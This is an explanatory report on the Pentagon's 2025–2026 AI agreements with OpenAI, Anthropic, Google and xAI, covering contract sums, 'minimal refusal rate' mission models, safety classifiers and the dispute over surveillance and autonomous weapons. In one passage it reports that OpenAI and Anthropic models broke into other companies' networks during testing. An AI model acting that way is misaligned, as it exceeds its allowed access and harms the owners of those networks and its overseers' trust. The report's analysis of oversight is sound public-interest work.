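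Embedding engineers takes up the time of scarce and expensive OpenAI staff, but it lets them see how people use the product day to day and fix problems on the spot. The engineers are also likely to build the product into local routines, and a command that has organised its work around one company's model, with that company's engineers on site, will find it harder to switch.

### Asking developers to forecast their own risks

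The most disputed shared task concerns safety. The companies agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what dangers future models might bring. Threat ideation roughly means thinking up ways a technology could fail or an enemy could exploit it.

The rationale in the contracts' shared text is that frontier developers have advanced methods of forecasting risk and "a clear vision of the next wave of frontier AI technological developments", so they can help the department understand the risks of models that are nearly ready and "avoid strategic surprise". This argument has some merit, because a developer can test a model before anybody outside the company has seen it, while an independent assessor who has never used the model can only extrapolate from older ones.

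Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the claim dubious. She told The Intercept that the developers had so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and had favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and asked whether such companies were fit to help design safeguards. She considers it a conflict of interest for developers to report on the risks of their own products, and a "subversion of democratic processes" when the decisions concern life and death. She wants independent assessments instead.

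Her point about the arms race is persuasive. The people forecasting that China will soon field better military AI are also selling American AI, and their forecast is a reason to buy it quickly. Google's briefings on adversaries raise the same problem. Warnings about existential risk are less useful for sales. They may make future models sound impressive, but they also give buyers a reason to slow down.

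The break-ins can support either side. They show that the developers do not fully control their models, which is a good reason to have somebody else test them. But the department would also want to hear about such problems early, and the developers were in a position to know first.

The quoted text would allow developers to warn Pentagon officials about a coming model while independent testers decide whether it is safe enough for a particular job. However, the Pentagon could come to use developers' forecasts in place of those tests. This is a realistic risk because the department's own Task Force Lima had listed weak testing methods among the problems with generative AI less than a year before the first agreement.

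Khlaaf had made a related criticism soon after the awards, telling DefenseScoop that, based on public information and evaluation results, the four companies' commercial models would probably fall short of the usual defense standards for systems that support critical military work. She argued that commercial models pose a greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes, and that the department had disregarded this. DefenseScoop noted that experimental and research contracts may not require formal testing or risk assessments, but Khlaaf thought these contracts clearly did.

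The agreements were formally experiments, so CDAO had a fair reason to start with lighter checks. That reason has since weakened, because OpenAI signed a deal for use on classified networks about eight months after its first agreement, and by then the work was hard to describe as a trial.

### Two million dollars each

Federal spending records list the exact sums. HigherGov reproduces the records for OpenAI (*HQ08832590012*), Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and AIQ Phase, the xAI company (*HQ08832590015*). All four agreements started with exactly the same obligation.

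| Developer | Ceiling | Obligated at award | Obligation as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | 1.0% |
| Anthropic | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | 1.0% |
| Google | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | 1.0% |
| xAI | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | 1.0% |
| Total | $800,000,000 | $7,999,992 | 1.0% |

NBC News reported that each contract had a floor of $2 million and a ceiling of $200 million, with the payout depending on how the partnership went. The floor matches the amount obligated, so each company could probably count on only about $2 million. OpenAI claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion at the time. Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million would be 2 percent of that. The amount obligated was less than two hours of revenue at the same rate.

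The spending records list each agreement's potential value as $2 million, the same as the obligation, instead of the expected $200 million, so a search for a $200 million award to OpenAI would not have found one. HigherGov therefore marks each agreement as fully funded. Either CDAO had not yet turned the other $198 million into priced options, or the officials who filled in the form left those options out.

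By the end of March 2026, OpenAI's obligation had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. HigherGov gives no reason for the extra dollar, which may have been a token payment to accompany a change in terms. The record dates from a month after OpenAI agreed to work on classified networks, so that large expansion had added at most a dollar to the recorded obligation. The department may have been paying for the classified work another way, or it may not yet have obligated anything for it. The records for the other three companies date from August 2025 and would not show later changes.

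The Pentagon's notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for all four agreements, but the spending records show those with Anthropic, Google and xAI running until July 2027, which matches Anthropic's description of a two-year deal. In June 2025 Breaking Defense had contrasted OpenAI's one-year schedule with the Pentagon's usual big technology contracts, which spread a large headline sum over many years and guarantee little of it. Nine months later, OpenAI's agreement looked much more like those contracts.

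### Why a small agreement could be worth having

A company with billions in revenue would not assign engineers and policy staff to the Pentagon for $2 million alone. The return also included the information described above and the chance of a follow-on production award, which could exceed the $200 million ceiling and would need no new competition if CDAO had chosen the company competitively.

The spending records suggest that CDAO kept this route open. They list all four agreements as competed through a program solicitation, and they record significant participation by each company, including Google, as a nontraditional contractor. They do not show how many other companies applied. The Intercept quotes no follow-on clause from the released pages, so it is unclear what, if anything, the agreements add to the general law.

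If the department paid a hypothetical $5 a month for each of the 3 million people with access to its chatbot portal, it would spend $180 million a year, nearly as much as the prototype ceiling. A one-in-ten chance of winning that business for a single year would be worth $18 million in expected revenue, nine times what CDAO had obligated to each company.

The companies' prospects may have been better or worse than this. All four had the same opportunity, so none could expect to be the only supplier. The government could press for very low prices, as it did when it bought their models for civilian agencies. Officials may also prefer to move to a standard contract once a prototype is finished.

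The department took its next big step, bringing OpenAI onto classified networks, by amending the company's 2025 agreement rather than making a follow-on award. The Intercept reports that the prototypes became the basis for the tools now running on those networks. Developers that had signed in 2025 therefore already had agreements to build on when the Pentagon wanted more, but they had to negotiate again each time it wanted new terms. Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down over one such amendment.

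## OpenAI: ChatGPT Gov, "mission models" and the 2026 classified agreement

In January 2025, OpenAI's ordinary usage policy applied to what it sold directly to the government. In February 2026, it signed an agreement that let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it kept its most important limits by writing them into the contract and enforcing them with software it controls. Outsiders can't fully verify this because only part of the contract is public.

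### The government versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov on 28 January 2025. It differed from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, mainly in where it ran. OpenAI hosts ChatGPT Enterprise itself, whereas agencies installed ChatGPT Gov in their own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Felipe Millon, who led OpenAI's government sales, said at a briefing covered by GovCIO Media that agencies could approve the product faster this way because it inherited security controls they already had.

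According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), self-hosting also made it easier for agencies to meet strict standards, including those for impact level 5, criminal justice records and arms-export data. OpenAI was still working towards the federal government's moderate and high security approvals for ChatGPT Enterprise, so agencies could use ChatGPT Gov in the meantime. The company was also considering a version for Azure's classified regions.

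ChatGPT Gov ran on GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial flagship at the time. OpenAI's usual usage policies applied, and the company announced no change to what the model would refuse. Government use of ChatGPT was still light. OpenAI counted 90,000 users in federal, state and local agencies who had sent 18 million messages since the start of 2024, or about 200 each in 13 months. The Air Force Research Laboratory used ChatGPT Enterprise to handle administration, do basic coding and teach staff about AI.

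OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Government initiative with its Pentagon agreement in June 2025. The initiative added "custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis", the first sign that some government customers might get a model that behaved differently, although OpenAI did not explain how. OpenAI promised that all uses would be consistent with its usage policies, but it had already rewritten those policies once and could do so again without anyone's approval. It presented the Pentagon work as administrative, giving as examples health care for military families, data on programmes and purchasing, and cyber defense, whereas the Pentagon's notice of the same agreement put warfighting first.

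On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) described safeguards that would support all lawful uses, a looser standard than the company's promise of June 2025. The product, ChatGPT Mil, opened to users on 31 August. Fortune (2026) reported that it keeps military data inside the portal's environment and that OpenAI does not train its models on that data.

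An OpenAI official suggested that Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, might use ChatGPT Mil to plan disaster relief, and that logistics staff might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Tucker that they did not want the portal's models used for combat. The ban on classified material probably does more to prevent this than the officials' wishes, since detailed attack plans are usually classified.

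### A model with "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement in early 2026 through a modification labelled P00003, soon after Hegseth had ordered the department to use models free of usage-policy limits on lawful military work. The text that the government released to The Intercept required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for unspecified "national security problem sets". It defined mission models as those that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

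A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The text set no number and did not describe the requests, so "minimal" could mean very different things. Suppose an intelligence office sends 1,000 requests and the commercial model refuses 80, of which 70 are harmless questions that mention bombs and 10 ask for something OpenAI prohibits. Refusals might count as minimal if OpenAI corrected the model's mistakes, leaving 10, or if it removed the safeguard, leaving none.

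Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". The Intercept pointed out that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so a model for targeting would need much looser rules. Hegseth's January order makes it more likely that the Pentagon wanted models close to what Khlaaf described. Khlaaf was also uneasy about companies setting the guardrails at all, however strict, because she thinks the state is responsible for deciding how to fight.

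The dispute is over whether OpenAI agreed to the phrase. The Intercept also obtained a document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The government's lawyer at first confirmed that the released text was the signed version, but withdrew that answer after the reporters contacted OpenAI.

Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, got in touch next. He suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.

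OpenAI's account is more definite. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the department had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the department had agreed to remove it. He said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such a requirement. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Bliss's denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it could be true even if the phrase was in force for a few weeks before a later modification replaced it. Evans's denial rules that out. A false denial would also be risky while a lawsuit might force the government to release the real document, which is some reason to believe Evans. The lawyer's first answer and the absence of any draft marking on the document are evidence against him. The signature of 6 February proves that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003, but not which one. OpenAI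 did not provide the final text, which would have settled the question, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the correct version that its lawyer promised.

Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

The next version of the agreement, dated 27 February, is P00004 if the numbering is consecutive. It has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted all the text below it. The heading shows that mission models were still part of the work three weeks after OpenAI accepted P00003, but not how the two sides defined them by then or how often they expected the models to refuse. An unredacted copy would show the terms from 27 February onwards, but only the executed P00003 could show what OpenAI accepted on 6 February.

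### The classified-network agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI negotiated the 27 February agreement in about three days, as Anthropic's talks over similar terms were collapsing. Negotiations began on the Wednesday and OpenAI signed on the Friday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the AI blogger thezvi. Sam Altman announced the deal that night. He said it reflected OpenAI's prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement of "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026).

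OpenAI explained its decision the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes two paragraphs of the contract. The company said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. It said it also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies, and had asked the department to offer every developer the same terms. It named three uses of its technology as "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

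The contract lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". Those qualifications add little, because the department sets its own operational requirements and many of the protocols. The June 2025 promise allowed OpenAI to object to any lawful use that its policy prohibited, but to object under the new terms it needs either a specific exception in the contract or a safeguard it is free to apply.

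The text OpenAI published does not specify who decides what is lawful. thezvi concluded from the company's statements that OpenAI was trusting the department to decide. Altman had said that interpreting the law was not OpenAI's job, but also that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the department considered them legal. Refusing such orders would seem to require OpenAI to do some interpretation of the law itself.

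#### Autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions

OpenAI's red line on weapons is absolute, but the contract clause bars the department from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause also cites the requirement in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, that such systems be rigorously tested in realistic conditions before deployment.

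If a base used the model to defend itself against a swarm of drones, the clause would allow the model to recommend targets while an officer approved each shot. Once the department had done the testing, the model could also assign interceptors to targets and fire them without anyone's approval, unless an existing rule required human control of that weapon. The clause's limits therefore depend largely on policy that the department itself writes.

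The clause likewise bars the model from making other high-stakes decisions only where the same authorities already require a person's approval. It would not stop an agency from scoring travellers automatically if no rule required human approval, although the surveillance terms might.

#### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI relied more on where the model runs. It supplies the model only through the cloud and does not install it on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as those on drones. OpenAI argued that the agreement could not permit a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board.

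This restriction is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep attacking after the enemy jams its radio. It is less of an obstacle for the base in the example above, where a model in a distant data centre could choose targets and send them to the interceptors as long as the connection held. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because any such use would run in the cloud anyway.

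#### Domestic surveillance

For intelligence work, the February text required any handling of private information to comply with several surveillance laws and orders and with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". It also barred use for domestic law enforcement except where allowed by other laws and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police.

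Most of this repeats rules that already bound the department. The prohibition on monitoring might have added something, but it covered only "unconstrained" monitoring, and almost any internal procedure is a constraint of some kind. The word "private" was a bigger problem, and OpenAI went back to the Pentagon about it within days.

#### Control of the safety stack

The "safety stack" is the set of filters, monitoring and model training that OpenAI places around its system. OpenAI said it kept full discretion over the stack and would not supply models with their "guardrails off". It said it would run and update its own filters, called classifiers, to verify for itself that nobody crossed its red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop", but OpenAI did not say whether they could see or stop individual requests.

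OpenAI could keep these promises with a model trained to refuse less often than the public ChatGPT, as long as the model kept some safeguards. The promises also come from OpenAI's description of the deal, and the two contract paragraphs it published do not mention the safety stack. The relevant terms may be in the redacted "System Oversight" section.

The missing text matters because the broad permission could undercut OpenAI's discretion. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they thought a developer that accepted "all lawful use" could not then build filters to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, though thezvi added that they might be wrong. If they are right, OpenAI can deliberately block only what the contract separately prohibits, so a narrowly worded prohibition would allow only a narrow filter.

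#### Changes in the law and breaches

OpenAI said that its contract held the department to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood in February 2026, even if they later changed. thezvi found that almost all the legal opinions on this claim disagreed with it. The claim is stronger for Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites by date, than for surveillance, where the contract lists laws by name and refers to "applicable" directives. The phrase "Department policy" in the weapons clause has no date either, so a future policy that required less human control might loosen the restriction.

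OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, as with any other contract. It would first have to detect the breach, which is why its claim to run its own classifiers matters so much. In early March, after the agreement was signed, thezvi reported that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks.

### The March amendment on bought data

Data brokers sell records of people's phone locations, browsing and spending. Fortune (2026) described a long-standing warning from experts that AI can automatically combine such records, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do this for huge numbers of people. The legality of such analysis is unclear. Axios' *Scoop* noted that the February contract mentioned only "private information", which would have left data from brokers "up for grabs".

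After a weekend of criticism, Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, to rework the contract. On 2 March, Altman told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The company published new contract language the same day.

Under the first of the amendment's two parts, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data.

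Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, thought the new wording was an improvement if the department applied it in good faith. He said current law lets intelligence agencies analyse Americans using commercial databases, so a real limit on this would go beyond the law. He then described how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around the wording. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the amendment cites, defines surveillance in terms of intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that analysing purchased data isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to get around, but both suggest following somebody over time. A single search for everyone in Tulsa who went to a mosque and booked a trip to New York has no named target and isn't ongoing, so the lawyer would say it is neither.

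Three uses show how much the amendment changed.

| Use of the model | February text | With the March amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Following one named American for a month with location data from a broker | Probably allowed, if bought data is not "private information" | Forbidden as deliberate tracking |
| Searching bought data once for everyone who visited a certain mosque | Probably allowed for the same reason | Forbidden on an ordinary reading, allowed on the "evil" lawyer's |
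| Analysing a foreign suspect's messages, some of them exchanged with an American | Allowed if it complies with the surveillance laws | Probably still allowed, because the American is not the deliberate target |

The clearest gain is in the first row. The second row describes a kind of search that AI makes easy to run on a whole city, and the amendment leaves open whether it is allowed. But the amendment gives OpenAI a good basis for programming its filters to refuse such a search, which thezvi thought could be a stronger practical barrier than the wording alone.

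OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement. The language OpenAI published does not include this commitment. The parties had not formally signed the amendment when Axios reported it.

### Objections and replies

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement in March. Her departure suggests serious unease among senior staff, though it doesn't show what the contract permits. On 6 March protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the Capitol.

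Much of the outside criticism was about the agreement's reliance on existing law. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, reported doubts about whether the limits would hold under current laws and policies. OpenAI answered that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. It added that the contract, the safety stack and its own staff would each provide protection. This answer is more convincing about an official who makes a mistake or ignores the rules than about a department that has a legal argument for what it wants to do, because the contract adopts many of the department's own standards.

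In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman objected to settling such questions in contracts, which she called "regulation by contract" and said may be poorly suited to governing surveillance and autonomous weapons. The March amendment illustrates her concern, since a company and a Pentagon official apparently settled a limit on the surveillance of Americans over a weekend, and Congress had no part in it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the department was in the business of warfighting and that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

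OpenAI also drew criticism for claiming that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It said that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies. thezvi replied that Anthropic's government model already had refusals, monitoring classifiers and engineers on site, and that the February wording OpenAI had made public was no stronger than Anthropic's original terms. Neither contract is public in full, so the comparison depends partly on what people close to the negotiations chose to disclose.

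By September, The Intercept had concluded that the deal allowed any use the government considered legal. This is close to right for the February text but too strong if the March amendment is in force, because the amendment's limit on bought data goes beyond current law. In September, Evans told The Intercept, without mentioning any conditions, that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines, including "no use of OpenAI technology" to "direct autonomous weapons systems". The clause that OpenAI published in February forbids this only where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so either the signed agreement is stricter than the published extract or Evans left out the condition.

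## Anthropic: Claude Gov, two limits on use, and the failed renegotiation

Anthropic's Claude was running on a classified military system about 15 months before OpenAI agreed to supply models for one. When the Pentagon reopened its contract terms with Anthropic in autumn 2025, the company offered to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted no restrictions beyond the law. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026, the day before OpenAI signed.

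### What Claude Gov was

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, in early June 2025. The Pentagon had been using it since March through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit. Only people working in classified environments had access. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) suggested using the models for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment.

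Anthropic said these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defense documents better, handle more of the languages and dialects that agencies care about, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) that the company had built them using feedback from agencies. Anthropic said it had put them through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no refusal rates.

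The experience of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 shows why an agency might want a separate model. The agency was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A public-health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, but a model built for the public may treat such questions as a warning sign. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a later ruling in the same case.

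That ruling also describes how the safeguards differed, in findings that neither side disputed.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general rules | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic can enforce only as contract terms |

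Anthropic could not read the military's prompts either. These findings contradict part of thezvi's March report, which said that Claude Gov's classifiers could block requests and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. They also make OpenAI's comparison of the two companies' deals look fairer than it did at the time. If OpenAI really can run and update its own filters on a classified network, it has a technical control that Anthropic lacked.

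Anthropic's part in a deployment ended when it handed over the model. Cloud providers and the department then tested the model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. Once the model was installed, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. Releasing an improved version required training a new model and repeating the tests.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called his company the first frontier developer to deploy models on the government's classified networks. The company dates its support for American forces from June 2024, according to Deseret News (2026), but the court's March order puts the start in November 2024, when Claude became available through Palantir. Microsoft and Palantir had agreed in August 2024 to offer GPT-4 in classified settings, so Amodei's claim depends on whose model was actually running first. Ma (2026)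 reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Anthropic had also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The limits in force in 2025

The Intercept obtained pages of Anthropic's July 2025 agreement but quoted no limits on use from them. When Anthropic announced the deal, it mentioned "strict usage policies" but did not list them. It also said it would build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data, which means training the models further on military material.

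According to the court record, the companies whose platforms gave the military access to Claude agreed to a special version of Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026, that version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. That policy looks wider than the exceptions Anthropic announced in June 2024, when it kept its ban on malicious cyber operations.

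The Northern District of California found that the special policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court's earlier order described "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both, so the policy may at first have covered them under general rules without naming them. thezvi, who had not seen the contract, was confident that the 2025 agreement named them explicitly. Either way, both uses were prohibited when CDAO, already under Hegseth, signed in July 2025.

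Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, remembered the terms as much more restrictive. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had found 25 pages of things he could not do, including using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He called it a contract for an insurance company and blamed "Biden people" for signing it. But the CDAO agreement dates from six months into Trump's second term, so he may have been thinking of the 2024 terms for using Claude through Palantir.

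His account is also hard to reconcile with a memorandum he wrote on 2 March 2026, in which he complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude in warfighting systems that was "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms with a prime contractor. The contracts may have had different rules, or Claude may have been used in that operation for something other than planning strikes.

### Hegseth's January memorandum

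On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy, one of three memoranda on AI and data that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he told the department's acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

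Both instructions appeared under a heading that rejected "utopian idealism" about responsible AI. The same paragraph banned models with ideological "tuning" and gave CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity". Hegseth was treating two different problems as one. A politically slanted model may give an officer a wrong answer, but a usage policy restricts what the officer may do with the model and doesn't change its answers.

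Much of the rest was about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He created a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend. He ordered programme managers to use open designs that other companies' products could connect to, so that components would be easier to replace.

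The quarrel with Anthropic began before the memorandum, as Pentagon officials had been asking for the same clause since the autumn. The memorandum turned their request into a rule for every AI contract, which made an exception for one company much harder to grant.

### The talks, from autumn 2025 to 26 February

Michael took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025 and set out to renegotiate with all the model providers. That autumn, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The department said Anthropic must first remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use all versions of Claude "for all lawful uses". The Intercept describes the deal that Anthropic eventually refused as one for classified networks, so the talks seem to have covered more than the portal.

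Amodei and Michael met on 4 December and traded emails and draft contract language for the next three months. In early January, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Palantir, whose software used Claude, had a part in the operation. Someone at Anthropic then asked Palantir about Claude's role, and an alarmed Palantir executive told the Pentagon. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but Michael took it as a threat.

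After weeks of silence, Michael emailed that month saying he hoped for Amodei's "revised POV", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei repeated his limits and, in a detailed email on 15 January, wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

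Both men also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies. Michael told reporters in February that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then stop it doing "Department of War things". In private he called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and offered one more chance to agree on principles. Amodei replied by email on 15 February that some of Anthropic's intent might have got lost in the exchanges over legal wording. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the opening of that email.

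Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

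The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new wording made "virtually no progress" and came with "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. Amodei published his refusal on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Hegseth announced the designation the next day.

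### What the two limits covered

The limit on weapons applied to fully autonomous weapons, a use the court papers call lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei (2026) described these weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* as ones that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, which he considered vital. Under his definition, Claude could pick out a vehicle in drone footage and recommend a strike, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

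The other limit was on mass domestic surveillance. Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but objected to using it to combine Americans' records, such as their movements, web browsing and associations, into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He did not say how many people make surveillance "mass", and thezvi notes that the phrase is not a standard term in American law. The contract therefore had to define it, and much of the final argument was about the definition.

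### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's case started from the premise that elected officials, acting under the law, decide how the armed forces fight. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department and that it could choose another supplier, but he did not accept that declining to sell Claude for two purposes amounted to making those decisions. He would plainly be right in an ordinary market, where the military could buy from someone else. In early 2026, though, the Pentagon had no other frontier model running on its classified systems, so Anthropic's limits on Claude also limited, for a while, what the military could do with frontier AI on those systems.

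The next premise was that existing rules already provide enough protection. Michael pointed to the department's many policies and safety tests. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's statement that the military must obey the law whatever Anthropic's policy says. Anthropic replied that the law allows some of what it feared. Hegseth's own memorandum also weakens this premise. Many of the protections Michael had in mind are department policy, and Hegseth had just created a board to waive such requirements and listed testing among the areas where he wanted fewer obstacles.

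Michael also argued that nobody can write down every legitimate exception in advance for a department of three million people. The official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Michael asked Anthropic to imagine hundreds of drones attacking a base while its troops slept, too many for people to shoot down, and an AI system that could stop them with a laser. By his account, Anthropic granted an exception. He then raised the case of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond, and the process began again.

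This is a good objection to 25 pages of prohibitions but a weaker one against just two limits. The boundaries of those limits would still cause problems, though. Michael told Amodei that the military does not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons, and a launcher that protects a base can often be used to attack one.

Finally, he argued that a supplier with its own rules might fail the military in a crisis. After the Venezuela raid, he wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight and left troops at risk. He told Hegseth and listeners of the All-In podcast, Ma reported, that this was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who realised how much they depended on one company.

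Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during a battle, because it had no access to installed models. Claude Gov did keep some trained refusals, but the department could look for bad ones in its own tests before deployment. Contract language allowing "any lawful use" would not have removed the trained refusals from the model. The more realistic danger was that Anthropic would stop supplying new models after a disagreement. Amodei tried to address this by promising to keep Claude available during any move to another provider. Michael's remedy was to have several suppliers on the same terms, which would have reduced the danger whether or not Anthropic kept its limits.

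### Anthropic's argument on weapons

Amodei objected to supplying Claude for weapons that choose and attack their own targets, mostly on engineering grounds. He argued that frontier models make mistakes their developers cannot reliably predict, and that with nobody there to catch them, those mistakes may kill civilians or American troops. A company should not knowingly supply a product for a job the product cannot do safely, so Anthropic would not supply Claude for these weapons yet. Amodei added that such weapons would lack the judgment of professional soldiers and needed guardrails that did not exist, though he allowed that they might one day be critical to national defense.

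The evidence for the engineering claim was indirect. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the company had never tested Claude for either of the disputed uses, so its view of how Claude would perform in a weapon must have come from how the model behaved in other work. That is a sound reason not to vouch for Claude in a weapon, but weaker support for the claim that it would fail, and the Pentagon could fairly have answered that its own testers should find out. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making such systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

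The Pentagon said publicly that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions. Michael was more candid about wanting autonomous weapons. His main example was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with some interceptors in space, because no person could tell a warhead from a decoy and fire within 90 seconds. He conceded that Anthropic was open to this use.

Anthropic's flexibility on missile defense was consistent with its argument. If a model misidentifies one object in a hundred, a missile defense system that relies on it will usually just waste an interceptor when it errs, and doing nothing would be worse. A weapon choosing human targets in a city with the same error rate would kill one bystander for every 99 correct choices, and a commander can often wait for somebody to check those targets. The remaining disagreement was about weapons that choose human targets, which the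 Pentagon said it did not plan to use without people involved.

### Anthropic's argument on surveillance

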